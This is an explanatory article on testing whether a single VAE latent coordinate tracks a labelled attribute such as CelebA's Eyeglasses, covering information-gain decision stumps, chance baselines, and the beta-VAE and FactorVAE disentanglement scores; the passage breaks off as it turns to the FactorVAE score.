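# Testing whether a single latent coordinate tracks a human-labelled attribute: information gain, disentanglement scores and CelebA

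## What does it mean for one latent coordinate to track an attribute?

An image model that learns without labels compresses each picture into a short list of numbers called the latent code, and each number is a latent coordinate. Nobody gives the coordinates a meaning beforehand, but researchers often notice that changing one changes a recognisable feature of the picture, such as the angle of a head or the colour of skin. Separately, people have labelled large collections of photographs to show which faces smile, wear hats or wear glasses. Researchers call these labelled properties attributes. They can use the labels to test whether a coordinate really varies with an attribute or only appears to in a handful of pictures.

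The question comes from the study of disentangled representations, in which different coordinates encode different factors of variation. Researchers use labels only after training, to evaluate the representation. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, give the usual reasons for training without them: labels cost money, people apply them inconsistently, and people miss factors that are hard for them to see.

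### Autoencoders and VAEs

An autoencoder consists of two functions, usually neural networks. The encoder turns an image into a code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. In *Autoencoders*, Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes (2020) describe training as a search for the pair of functions that minimises the average difference between input and output. Michelucci (2022), in *An Introduction to Autoencoders*, traces the idea to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams in 1986. A colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, and a code may have only ten or a few dozen, so the network cannot simply copy the pixels and has to exploit regularities in the images.

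Nothing in this set-up gives an individual coordinate a meaning. If we replaced a working autoencoder's ten coordinates with ten different mixtures of them, and had the decoder undo the mixing first, the rebuilt images would be exactly the same.

The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, adds noise and a price. For each image $x$ the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j$ for every coordinate $j$. The model then draws the code at random, $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\epsilon$ with $\epsilon$ standard Gaussian noise, and the decoder has to rebuild the image from that noisy draw. Training maximises

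$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

averaged over the images. Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes for that image, and the first term rewards good reconstruction. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero when they coincide. It compares the code's distribution with a fixed prior $p(z)$, a standard bell curve in each coordinate.

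*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) treats each coordinate as a noisy channel. If a coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image, it transmits no information and its KL penalty is zero. To transmit information, its mean has to vary between images or its noise has to shrink, and either change increases the penalty. Researchers usually take a coordinate's value for a photograph to be its mean, $\mu_j$, without the noise.

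### Entropy and mutual information

How well a latent coordinate tracks an attribute is usually measured in bits. The entropy of an uncertain outcome is $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$, summed over the possible results. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because heads is a fairly safe guess, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits.

Suppose somebody peeks at the fair coin and reports the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. Before the report the uncertainty is 1 bit, and after it 0.47 bits remain. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between coin and report:

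$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y).$$

A report about some other coin would have zero mutual information with this coin's result. A report that was always wrong would have the full bit, because the listener could flip the answer.

The test measures how much information the latent coordinate gives about the attribute. That amount cannot exceed the attribute's own entropy. If one face in sixteen wore glasses, the attribute's entropy would be about 0.34 bits, so even a perfect coordinate could not carry more than that.

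### What β-VAE and FactorVAE add

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, changed the VAE by a single number, a weight $\beta$ on the KL term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is the ordinary VAE. The hypothesis was that a larger $\beta$ penalises information in the code more heavily, so the model must find a compact description, and that the prior, whose coordinates are independent, pushes the code's coordinates towards independence too. If independent factors generated the images, encoding one factor per coordinate should give a compact description.

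Burgess and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why the factors should line up with single coordinates rather than with mixtures of them. Factors differ in how much they help reconstruction, so the model does best when it transmits some more precisely than others. The encoder sets its noise separately for each coordinate, so it can give factors different precision only if they sit in different coordinates. In a toy dataset of a blurred dot at varying positions, their ordinary VAE spread the two position factors over four coordinates, while β-VAE used two. They also gave a simplified model the true factors of some small drawn shapes and slowly raised the amount of information it could transmit. The model encoded position first, then added size, then shape, and finally rotation.

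The order matters for an attribute like glasses, which cover few pixels. Higgins and colleagues warn that raising $\beta$ blurs the reconstructions and can drop factors that change the pixels only slightly. A model trained with a high $\beta$ might leave glasses out of the code altogether.

Kim and Mnih located the cause of the blur. Averaged over the data, the KL term splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

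where $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. The second part encourages independent coordinates. The first is the mutual information between image and code, and penalising it throws away what the decoder needs. FactorVAE therefore goes back to the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts a penalty aimed at dependence alone:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big).$$

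The last divergence is the total correlation, which is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent. Computing it directly is impractical, so Kim and Mnih take a batch of codes and shuffle each coordinate separately across the batch. This removes any dependence between coordinates but preserves each coordinate's distribution. They train a second network to tell real codes from shuffled ones and use its predicted probabilities to estimate the penalty. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, independently proposed an equivalent penalty, with a training method that needs no second network.

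Kim and Mnih say that low total correlation is not sufficient for disentanglement, because a code of pure noise has a total correlation of zero but carries no information about the image.

### CelebA and the synthetic datasets

CelebA, the standard collection of labelled faces, comes from MMLAB, a laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Its official page, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, lists 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, each labelled with 40 yes/no attributes such as Smiling, Eyeglasses, Male, Young, Wavy Hair and Attractive. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) hired a professional company to label the photographs for *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, but some labels are less dependable than others. Their own network, trained on the labels, reached 99% accuracy on Eyeglasses but only 66% on Oval Face. The photographs therefore contain enough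 information to tell whether someone is wearing glasses, and a latent code that doesn't capture this has missed information that was available.

In the synthetic datasets, by contrast, somebody chooses the factors first and a program draws the pictures from them. In *dSprites* (2017), Matthey, Higgins and colleagues rendered a white square, ellipse or heart on black at 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 32 by 32 positions. Every combination appears exactly once, which makes 737,280 images. They describe the dataset as a "unit test" of disentanglement. In *3D Shapes Dataset* (2018), often called Shapes3D, Burgess and Kim did the same for a coloured object in a coloured room, with six factors and 480,000 images.

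These variables are ground-truth factors. An experimenter can obtain a thousand images that share one size and vary in everything else, and the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores require this kind of control. CelebA does not allow it, because its attributes occur only in the combinations found in its celebrity photos. An experimenter cannot, for example, get the same face, pose and lighting without the glasses. Kim and Mnih acknowledge that their definition of disentanglement, one coordinate for one factor, allows no correlations between factors and so suits synthetic data better than most realistic data.

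### Four claims that are easy to run together

Take a model with a ten-coordinate code, $z_1$ to $z_{10}$, and the attribute Eyeglasses. "The model has learned about glasses" could mean any of these:

1. The code as a whole contains the attribute. Given all ten numbers and any rule whatever, one could tell whether the face wears glasses.
2. Some direction in the code predicts it. A weighted sum of the ten numbers, compared with one threshold, is enough.
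3. One coordinate predicts it. Comparing $z_7$ with a threshold is enough.
4. That coordinate carries nothing else. Among faces with glasses, and again among faces without, $z_7$ does not vary with age, pose or anything else.

Each of these can be true even when the next one on the list is false. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that half the faces wear glasses and that the ten coordinates are independent, each with a standard normal distribution.

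Suppose a face wears glasses exactly when $z_1$ and $z_2$ have the same sign. The code then contains the full 1 bit of information about the attribute. But predictions from $z_1$ alone are right half the time, which is chance, and the same is true of $z_2$. No single direction captures the attribute fully, since even the best weighted sum of the two coordinates predicts it correctly only 62.5% of the time.

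Suppose instead that a face wears glasses exactly when the ten coordinates add up to more than zero. A direction in the latent space then predicts the attribute perfectly, but any single coordinate, with its best threshold, is right only about 60% of the time. Someone who tested the coordinates one by one would conclude that the model barely encodes glasses. Kim and Mnih point out that a factor can lie along a linear combination of dimensions in this way, and give this as a reason to distrust scores that rest on a linear classifier. The example is also a problem for FactorVAE's hope that independent coordinates will align with the factors, because its coordinates are independent and their total correlation is zero. Higgins and colleagues note that standard statistical methods such as principal component analysis also produce independent coordinates that do not in general align with the factors.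 For β-VAE, they report that alignment with factors people find intuitive is "not guaranteed", though very common in their experiments.

Liu and colleagues found an intermediate case in their face network. For each attribute, a different set of about a tenth of the neurons gave 90% of the full performance. That is concentrated, but still many more neurons than one, and the network had been trained on the labels.

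A single coordinate can also predict glasses while encoding several other attributes. When Higgins and colleagues trained an ordinary VAE on CelebA, the coordinate that turned the head also changed the expression, the apparent gender and the presence of glasses. A coordinate might also predict glasses without representing them. If older people wear glasses more often, a coordinate for age will predict glasses somewhat better than chance.

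Saying that $z_7$ tracks Eyeglasses means at least that Eyeglasses can be predicted from $z_7$ alone. Calling $z_7$ "disentangled" normally also means that it carries no other information. *Relevance Factor VAE* (2019) gives the example of a face, where moving the pose coordinate should turn the head and leave identity, gender, skin colour and expression unchanged. Even if $z_7$ meets this stricter requirement, other coordinates may also carry information about Eyeglasses. On the drawn shapes, for example, β-VAE used two coordinates for rotation, roughly the sine and cosine of the angle, which is a sensible way to encode a circular quantity.

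A further difficulty is that yes/no attributes, such as whether a person is wearing glasses, are discrete, while the coordinates of these models are continuous. Kim and Mnih found that neither β-VAE nor FactorVAE could robustly capture shape, the only discrete factor in dSprites, and they attributed this partly to the lack of discrete coordinates.

### Latent traversals

For several years, the main evidence that a coordinate tracked an attribute was the latent traversal, a row of decoded images. To make one, a researcher encodes a photograph, varies one of the ten coordinates in steps from, say, −3 to 3 while holding the other nine fixed, and decodes each step. If the head turns from left to right and nothing else changes, the coordinate appears to track pose.

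Higgins and colleagues used β-VAE traversals on CelebA to show separate coordinates for head angle, emotion, hair style, skin colour and image saturation. Another coordinate went from an elderly man to a younger woman, changing both age and gender, which CelebA labels separately. They also noted that InfoGAN, a different kind of model, sometimes isolated sunglasses, which β-VAE did not precisely disentangle.

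A traversal shows what the decoder does when a coordinate changes, which labels cannot show, but it is poor evidence for comparing models. Kim and Mnih point out that a fair comparison would need many traversals, covering several starting images, training runs and moments in training, and that having a person judge them all is slow and subjective. In an earlier workshop version, they added that such judgments are not reproducible. Their own results also show that traversals from the best run can hide problems that appear in other runs. On 3D Shapes, the best β-VAE and the best FactorVAE both produced traversals that captured the factors of variation, but across many random seeds both methods struggled to separate shape from scale.

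Visual inspection has some value. On the drawn shapes, Higgins and colleagues found that the values of $\beta$ they would have picked by eye closely matched those they picked with their numerical score. But that dataset had only a handful of known factors and no background, and they had no such score to check against for faces. Kim and Mnih wrote in 2018 that inspecting traversals was the only viable option where the ground-truth factors are unavailable, and they judged FactorVAE on CelebA by traversals alone. CelebA does, however, have 40 labels per photograph. They don't provide the same face with and without glasses, but anyone can sort all 202,599 photographs by their value of $z_7$ and use the labels to count how many show glasses in each part of the range.

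## How does the stump and information-gain test work?

Sorting the photographs by $z_7$ and counting the glasses produces a long list of counts. The test reduces the list to one number by cutting it in two. A rule that compares one coordinate with one threshold is a decision stump, and its information gain is the average drop in the attribute's entropy once someone knows which side of the threshold a photograph falls on:

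$$IG(t) = H(Y) - \big[\,p_{\text{above}}\,H(Y_{\text{above}}) + p_{\text{below}}\,H(Y_{\text{below}})\,\big].$$

Here $Y$ is the attribute, $p_{\text{above}}$ is the share of photographs with $z > t$, and $H(Y_{\text{above}})$ is the entropy of the attribute among those photographs. The bracket is usually written $H(Y \mid z > t)$. The normalised information gain is the gain divided by $H(Y)$. It ranges from 0, when the two sides have the same share of photographs with glasses, to 1, when all the photographs with glasses are on one side and all those without are on the other.

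### The procedure

1. Encode every labelled image and store the mean $\mu_j$ of each coordinate.
2. Sort the training images by one coordinate.
3. Place a threshold between each pair of neighbouring values in turn, and compute the gain for one attribute.
4. Keep the threshold with the highest gain.
5. Repeat for every coordinate and every attribute, which fills a table of gains.
6. Fix the thresholds and compute the gains again on images that played no part in choosing them.

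A single pass through the photographs, sorted by coordinate value, covers every possible cut, because moving the threshold past one more photograph changes the counts by one. *SEMASIA* (2026) gives CelebA's official split as 162,770 training, 19,867 validation and 19,962 test images. With ten coordinates and 40 attributes, the training set has about 65 million candidate cuts, which an ordinary computer can check quickly.

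The validation images are useful for choosing the best coordinate. *SPARC* (2025) does this with a sparse autoencoder, which has many latents, only a few of them active for any one input. For each of 432 yes/no tasks, the researchers narrowed 8,192 latents to 20 candidates, chose the best one on validation data, and reported its score on a separate test set.

Step 6 computes gain from fresh counts, so the gain can never be negative. A stump would therefore still get credit if faces with glasses fell above its threshold in training but below it in the test set. A stricter version also keeps the training proportions, treats them as predicted probabilities, and measures how many bits per image they save compared with always predicting the overall rate. The saving is negative when the rule fails on new images.

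### Where the test comes from

Both parts of the test come from decision-tree learning. Ross Quinlan's ID3 algorithm, published in 1986, builds a tree of questions for classifying examples. It computes the information gain of every available input, splits the examples on the input with the highest gain, and repeats this within each group. In 1992 Wayne Iba and Pat Langley introduced the name "decision stump" for a tree that stops after the first split.

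Quinlan wanted good classifiers. Networks trained on the labels already recognise glasses far better than a stump does, but the stump is useful here because it is limited to one coordinate. A bigger tree could recognise glasses by combining several coordinates, so its success would show little about any one of them.

The information-gain version of the test for VAE coordinates has no obvious inventor. A close precedent is *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, 2017). It took the means from several VAEs, including some trained on CelebA, and fitted one or more thresholds to each coordinate separately. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of such metrics, describes this step as fitting a decision tree. However, Kumar et al. scored the thresholds by balanced accuracy rather than information gain. Balanced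 accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faces with the attribute and the accuracy on faces without it, so guessing scores 50%. They also fitted the thresholds on the test images, which slightly inflates every coordinate's score.

Kumar and colleagues gave a score of zero to any coordinate that hardly varies between images, a rule worth borrowing. A stump depends only on the order of the values, so its gain would be the same if every value of $z_7$ were a million times smaller. But the decoder receives each value with added noise, which would hide differences that small. Without the rule, a coordinate that the model effectively doesn't use could still score well as a detector of glasses.

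The threshold search is older than the VAE. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a nine-layer autoencoder without labels on ten million frames from YouTube videos, then looked for a neuron whose output separated faces from other images. For each neuron, they tried 20 thresholds equally spaced between its lowest and highest values on 37,000 test images and kept the best accuracy. The best neuron reached 81.7%, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face".

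More recently, researchers have used similar tests on sparse autoencoders trained on the internal activity of other networks. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) uses models trained on board games. Its "coverage" score turns each latent into a yes/no detector with a threshold, finds the best detector for each property of the board, and averages the results. The paper tests ten thresholds, from 0 to 0.9, and usually finds the best at 0.2 or lower. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) still uses this score for a network trained on the game Othello.

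Zero is a natural threshold for a sparse latent because it separates "off" from "on", but a VAE coordinate has no natural threshold. Suppose one face in sixteen wears glasses and a coordinate ranks all of them above all the other faces. A threshold between the two groups gains the full 0.34 bits, while a threshold at the median gains only 0.07. VAEs therefore need the search over thresholds, even though it also causes problems.

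### A worked example

Take 1,000 faces, 200 of them with glasses. The entropy of the attribute is

$$H(Y) = -0.2\log_2 0.2 - 0.8\log_2 0.8 = 0.722 \text{ bits}.$$

Suppose 250 faces lie above the threshold, and 150 of those wear glasses. That leaves 750 faces below, 50 of them with glasses. Above the threshold the share is 60%, with an entropy of 0.971 bits. Below, it is 6.7%, with an entropy of 0.353 bits. The average, weighted by the number of faces on each side, is

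$$0.25 \times 0.971 + 0.75 \times 0.353 = 0.508 \text{ bits},$$

so the gain is 0.722 − 0.508 = 0.214 bits. Normalised, this is 0.30: the stump removes 30% of the uncertainty about glasses. As a classifier, it answers "glasses" above the threshold and "no glasses" below, and gets 150 + 700 = 850 faces right. That is 85%, against 80% for always answering "no".

If 50 of the glasses wearers move from above the threshold to below it, and 50 faces without glasses move the other way, each side has 100 wearers. A face above the threshold is still three times as likely to have glasses as a face below it (40% against 13%). But "no" is now the better guess on both sides, so the stump's best accuracy is 80%, the same as with no stump. Its gain is 0.054 bits.

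The reason is that the two measures have different shapes. If a share $p$ of a group wears glasses, the best single guess is wrong for a share $\min(p, 1-p)$ of the group. Below one half this is a straight line, so splitting the group into two parts with different shares doesn't change the average error, as long as both shares stay under one half. Entropy is curved everywhere, so any split that gives the two parts different shares lowers the average entropy, and the information gain is positive.

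This matters a lot for rare attributes. A stump with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as the first one catches three in four glasses wearers and wrongly flags one in eight faces without glasses. Among 10,000 faces of which only 200 wear glasses, it flags 1,375, 150 of them correctly. "No" is still the better guess for both flagged and unflagged faces, so accuracy stays at 98%, the same as without the stump.

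The table compares these cases. Its F1 column gives the score that the board-game researchers used. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged faces that have glasses) and recall (the share of faces with glasses that the stump flags).

| Stump | Accuracy (always "no") | Balanced accuracy | F1 (always "yes") | Gain in bits | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 wearers in 1,000; 150 among the 250 above | 85% (80%) | 81% | 0.67 (0.33) | 0.214 | 0.30 |
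| 200 wearers in 1,000; 100 among the 250 above | 80% (80%) | 66% | 0.44 (0.33) | 0.054 | 0.08 |
| 200 wearers in 10,000; 150 among the 1,375 above | 98% (98%) | 81% | 0.19 (0.04) | 0.029 | 0.20 |

Balanced accuracy also detects the association in the lower two rows, so gain is not the only measure that avoids the weakness of plain accuracy. F1 needs more care, because a detector that labels every face as wearing glasses scores 0.33 when a fifth of them do, even though its gain is zero.

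The top and bottom rows describe the same stump on two populations. Its raw gain falls from 0.214 to 0.029 bits, mostly because there is less uncertainty to remove when glasses are rare. Normalising corrects for most of this, but the score still drops from 0.30 to 0.20. Comparisons of gains between a common attribute like Smiling and a rare one should therefore include the share of positives. Balanced accuracy stays the same, which is an advantage when measuring how well a coordinate separates the two groups regardless of their sizes.

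### What a single threshold loses

A stump's gain can't exceed the mutual information between the attribute and the coordinate. Write $S$ for the side of the threshold. Because $S$ depends only on $z$,

$$I(Y;z) = I(Y;S) + I(Y;z \mid S).$$

The first term on the right is the stump's gain. The second is the information that the exact value of $z$ adds once we know which side of the threshold it falls on, and it is never negative. Apart from sampling error, the gain is therefore a lower bound on the information the coordinate carries about the attribute, so a coordinate with a low gain may still be informative.

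How much information the stump loses depends on how the attribute relates to the coordinate. If the coordinate is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the probability that a face smiles equals the coordinate, the mutual information is 0.279 bits. The best stump cuts at 0.5 and gains 0.189 bits, about two thirds of that. A single threshold is a decent summary of a steady trend like this one.

The test does worse when an attribute occurs at both ends of the range. Suppose a coordinate turns the head from left to right, and an earring shows on every face in the quarter turned furthest left and the quarter turned furthest right, and on no others. The coordinate then determines the attribute completely and carries the full 1 bit. But a stump has only one threshold, so it can separate only one end from the rest. This gains at most 0.311 bits, and a threshold in the middle gains nothing. The figures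 are the same for an attribute that occurs only in the middle half. With several alternating bands, the loss could be larger still.

Finer binning solves this. If we cut the sorted faces into twenty equal groups instead of two, the information between group and attribute rises to the full one bit for the earring coordinate. For the steady smile coordinate, even four groups raise it to 0.251. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) cuts each latent into 20 bins in this way to compute the mutual information gap (MIG), a score based on how much more information the best latent has about an attribute than the second-best.

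Using more bins also adds noise, because each extra bin is another chance to fit an accident in the data. With one face per bin, every coordinate would appear to determine every attribute perfectly. Quinlan found the same problem with decision trees. A customer's membership number has very high information gain because it is different for every customer, but it doesn't help predict anything about the next customer. A stump is less prone to this because it has only two bins. It also produces a rule that a person can state in a sentence and check by looking at photographs near the threshold.

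Another alternative is AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) uses it for that reason. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen face with the attribute has a higher value of the coordinate than a randomly chosen face without it, and it doesn't depend on how common the attribute is. The sign of a latent coordinate is arbitrary, so the test should count an AUROC of 0.2 as equal to one of 0.8, an adjustment that information gain doesn't need.

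But AUROC is even worse than the stump at the earring problem. Half the faces with earrings lie above all the faces without them and half lie below, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5, the value for chance. *InfoDiffusion* (2023) counts an attribute as captured if at least one coordinate reaches an AUROC of 0.75, and this coordinate would fail even though it determines the attribute completely. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) lists, among its rules for ranking neurons, the difference between the average value for positives and the average for negatives, which would be zero here.

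*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) uses a smooth logistic curve instead of a stump. For each of 61 yes/no tasks, it fits the curve to each latent in turn and keeps the lowest cross-entropy, which is the average penalty for the curve's predicted probabilities. Subtracting that penalty, in bits, from the attribute's entropy gives a score on the same scale as information gain. A logistic curve captures the steady smile trend better than a step does, but it can only rise or fall, so it also fits poorly when an attribute is common at both ends of the latent's range.

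None of these methods helps when the information lies in a combination of coordinates. In the earlier example, where the glasses label depends on the sum of ten coordinates, the best stump on any one of them gains 0.03 of a possible 1 bit.

### How much gain comes from chance?

Even a coordinate of pure noise shows some gain, because the share of glasses above the threshold will almost never match the share below it exactly. For a threshold chosen in advance, the expected amount is easy to work out. Multiply the gain by $2N\ln 2$, where $N$ is the number of images, and the result is a standard statistic for testing whether two yes/no variables are independent. When they are, it follows approximately a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which has an average of 1. The expected gain from chance is therefore about

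$$\frac{1}{2N\ln 2} \text{ bits}.$$

With 1,000 faces, this expected amount is 0.0007 bits. The weaker stump in the worked example gains 0.054 bits, about 75 times as much. With twenty bins instead of two, the expected amount is 19 times as large, or 0.014 bits. Normalising divides the whole score, including the noise, by the attribute's entropy. Rare attributes have low entropy, so they get the largest normalised scores by chance.

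Searching for the best threshold increases the gain that noise alone can produce. With 1,000 faces and a fixed threshold, the gain from noise exceeds 0.0028 bits one time in twenty. That cutoff rises to roughly 0.0066 bits if the threshold can fall anywhere in the middle 80% of the sorted faces, and to about 0.010 for the best of ten independent coordinates. A gain of 0.008 bits from the best of ten coordinates would therefore look significant against the fixed-threshold figure but be within the range expected from noise. The approximation behind these figures breaks down when only a handful of faces have the attribute.

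Shuffling the labels measures the chance level directly, without a formula. One randomly reassigns the labels to the images, keeps the codes fixed, reruns the whole search, including the choice of threshold and coordinate, and records the best gain. Doing this 1,000 times gives 1,000 best gains produced by chance, and the gain on the real labels should exceed nearly all of them. Each shuffle needs the full search, because testing only the threshold that won on the real data would give a baseline that is much too low.

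In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) apply such a test to single neurons in TabPFN, a network for tabular data, using hospital emergency records. They measure the normalised mutual information between each neuron and each diagnosis. They examined 24 layers of 192 neurons and up to 354 diagnoses at the most detailed level, which gives as many as 1.6 million pairs. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would make about 80,000 of these pairs look significant. To avoid such false positives, they shuffle the labels and compare each observed score with the largest score anywhere in the shuffled table. They keep all the labels of a record together when shuffling, which preserves the relationships between diagnoses. Less than 1% of the neurons passed for both the strength of the association and its specificity to one diagnosis.

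Measuring the gain on held-out images removes most of the inflation without any shuffling, provided that both the coordinate and the threshold were chosen beforehand. Computing test-set gains for all ten coordinates and reporting the largest brings back some of the inflation.

CelebA has about twenty photographs of each person, which complicates the test. Some attributes, such as Male, are almost always the same in every photograph of a person, and a coordinate for face shape might be fairly stable too. For such a pair, the 19,962 test photographs behave more like a sample of about a thousand people, and the gain from chance could be up to twenty times what the formula gives for 19,962 independent images. Shuffling photographs one by one would underestimate this gain, so a better baseline swaps the labels of whole people. For a similar reason, Knauer and colleagues removed from their training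 data any patients who also appeared in the test data.

Beating shuffled labels shows that a coordinate and an attribute are associated, but not that training contributed to the association. Blond hair makes a photograph brighter, so a coordinate that averaged some pixels would beat the shuffled labels for Blond Hair. The face neuron reached 81.7%, compared with 64.8%, but when Le and colleagues took 100,000 simple linear filters at random from the training set, the best one reached 74%. More than half of the neuron's lead was therefore available without training a deep network. They then retrained the network on video frames from which they had removed the faces, and its best neuron reached only 72.5%. This comparison is much better evidence that the original network had learned something about faces.

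*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar comparison in its score. It matches each human-labelled attribute to the latent with the best F1, then subtracts the score that an untrained autoencoder gets from the same procedure. It does this because a larger autoencoder has more latents to choose from, so its best match improves even if its latents are no more meaningful. A ten-coordinate VAE can gain much less this way than an autoencoder with thousands of latents, but running the untrained version takes almost no compute and is worth doing for both.

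### What to report besides the best gain

Suppose $z_7$ has the highest normalised gain for Eyeglasses, at 0.30, well above both baselines. Interpreting this gain requires two more sets of numbers, both already in the table from step 5.

The first is the gain of the other coordinates on Eyeglasses, especially the second-highest gain. If $z_3$ comes second with 0.02, the information about glasses is mostly in $z_7$, at least as far as single thresholds can show, but not if $z_3$ scores 0.28. Kumar and colleagues give the same reason for subtracting the second-best coordinate's accuracy from the best one's in their own score.

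A close runner-up might carry the same information as the top coordinate, or each might detect glasses that the other misses. Their separate gains cannot distinguish these cases, since gains do not simply add up. To tell them apart, we can take Quinlan's next step, which is to split the faces by $z_7$ and measure the gain of $z_3$ within each side. If $z_3$ duplicates $z_7$, little gain will be left. Klotz and colleagues do something comparable with sparse autoencoders. They pick the latent that best matches an attribute, set aside the images it accounts for, and look for another latent that matches the remainder. For a bird's striped belly, their example, one latent might respond to stripes and another to bellies, and neither matches the label well alone.

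The second set contains the gains of $z_7$ on all the other attributes. Knauer and his co-authors summarise such scores as selectivity, which is a neuron's score for one concept divided by the sum of its scores for all concepts. If $z_7$ has normalised gains of 0.30 for Eyeglasses, 0.10 for Young, 0.05 for Male and zero for the rest, its selectivity for Eyeglasses is 0.30/0.45, or 67%. Leaving Young out of the list raises this to 86%, though the model hasn't changed. They warn that shorter lists of concepts tend to give higher selectivity. The full row of gains is therefore more useful than the ratio, although some of the gains may only reflect attributes that tend to occur together in the photographs.

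The row also covers only labelled attributes. CelebA has no label for head angle, so if $z_7$ turned the head as well as adding glasses, the turn might be visible only in a traversal and not in any of the 40 gains.

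## How do the beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores work, and where do they fail?

The program that draws synthetic pictures controls every factor, so a missing label for head angle would not matter there. An experimenter can hold one factor fixed, vary the others at random, and look for coordinates that do not change. A coordinate that encodes only size should stay constant across pictures of the same size, even when their positions and angles differ.

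The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores both use this idea, and each summarises a whole model in one number. Each score shares its name with the model from the same paper, but can evaluate any encoder.

### The β-VAE score

For a dataset with $K$ factors, the procedure of Higgins and colleagues is:

1. Pick one factor at random, say size.
2. Draw two images that share the same size, choosing every other factor independently for each image.
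3. Encode both images and take the absolute difference between their codes, coordinate by coordinate.
4. Repeat this for $L$ pairs and average the differences. The result is one list of numbers, one per coordinate, with the label "size".
5. Build many such lists, for all the factors, and train a linear classifier to predict from a list which factor was fixed.
6. Report the classifier's accuracy on new lists.

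If a coordinate has a standard normal distribution, two unrelated images differ on it by 1.13 on average. If $z_1$ encodes only size, its average difference drops to 0 when size is fixed, while the other coordinates stay at 1.13. The classifier then only has to find the coordinate whose average difference is 0. Higgins and colleagues chose a linear classifier so that it could not do complicated untangling itself.

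The β-VAE researchers tested the score on dSprites with four factors (two for position, plus scale and rotation), so guessing would get 25%. β-VAE scored 99.2% and an ordinary VAE 61.6%. The ordinary VAE's lead over guessing is less impressive given that the same network scored 44.1% before any training and the raw pixels scored 45.8%. The published figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers trained ten copies of each model, scored each three times, and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores to remove runs that had diverged.

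A score of 99% means that a classifier can almost always identify the fixed factor from the codes, but the factor's value may still be hard to read from them. Higgins and colleagues separately trained linear classifiers to predict the values themselves. From β-VAE's codes, the classifier picked the right rotation out of 40 only 20% of the time. Its accuracy for horizontal position was 52%, compared with 61% from principal component analysis, which had a β-VAE score of only 84.9%.

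### Three objections to the β-VAE score

Kim and Mnih first object that the score depends on how the classifier is trained. They found that the score of one fixed β-VAE kept rising as the classifier trained for longer. They stopped at 10,000 steps because each evaluation already took about half an hour on a GPU. The score also depends on $L$, the number of pairs. When Chen and colleagues scored 20 trained VAEs with different values of $L$, larger values raised the scores, narrowed the gaps between models and changed their ranking.

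Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Kumar and colleagues also applied the β-VAE score to dSprites, but with a different linear classifier. They reported 81.3% for an ordinary VAE and 80.7% for β-VAE with $\beta = 4$. Higgins and colleagues had reported 99.2% for β-VAE at the same setting, 38 points above their ordinary VAE. The classifier is only one possible cause of the discrepancy, since the trained models also differed and Higgins and colleagues had dropped their lower scores.

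The second objection is that a linear classifier can combine several coordinates, so the β-VAE score can be high even when no factor has a coordinate of its own. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) tests this with artificial encoders whose flaws are known. An encoder that rotates the factors so that each coordinate is a mixture of them got a β-VAE score of 0.96 but a FactorVAE score of 0.34, about the same as a random encoder's 0.33.

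Kim and Mnih consider their third objection the most important: the score can reach 100% when the model has separated only $K-1$ of the $K$ factors. Take pictures of a ball that vary in size, colour and position, and a model that encodes size in $z_1$, colour in $z_2$, and position nowhere. With many pairs per list, the average differences are:

| Fixed factor | Difference in $z_1$ | Difference in $z_2$ |
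|---|---|---|
| Size | 0 | 1.13 |
| Colour | 1.13 | 0 |
| Position | 1.13 | 1.13 |

A linear classifier can separate these three patterns perfectly. If both coordinates moved, the classifier predicts "position", which is correct even though the code contains no information about position. Kim and Mnih found this in a β-VAE trained on dSprites. The model used three coordinates for the two positions and scale, had none for rotation, and scored 100%.

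A model can ignore only one factor without lowering its score. If it ignores two, fixing either one produces the same pattern, so the classifier can only guess which was fixed. A model that cleanly separates $m$ of the $K$ factors and ignores the rest would score about $(m+1)/K$.

### The FactorVAE score

Kim and Mnih replaced the trained classifier with a count of votes:

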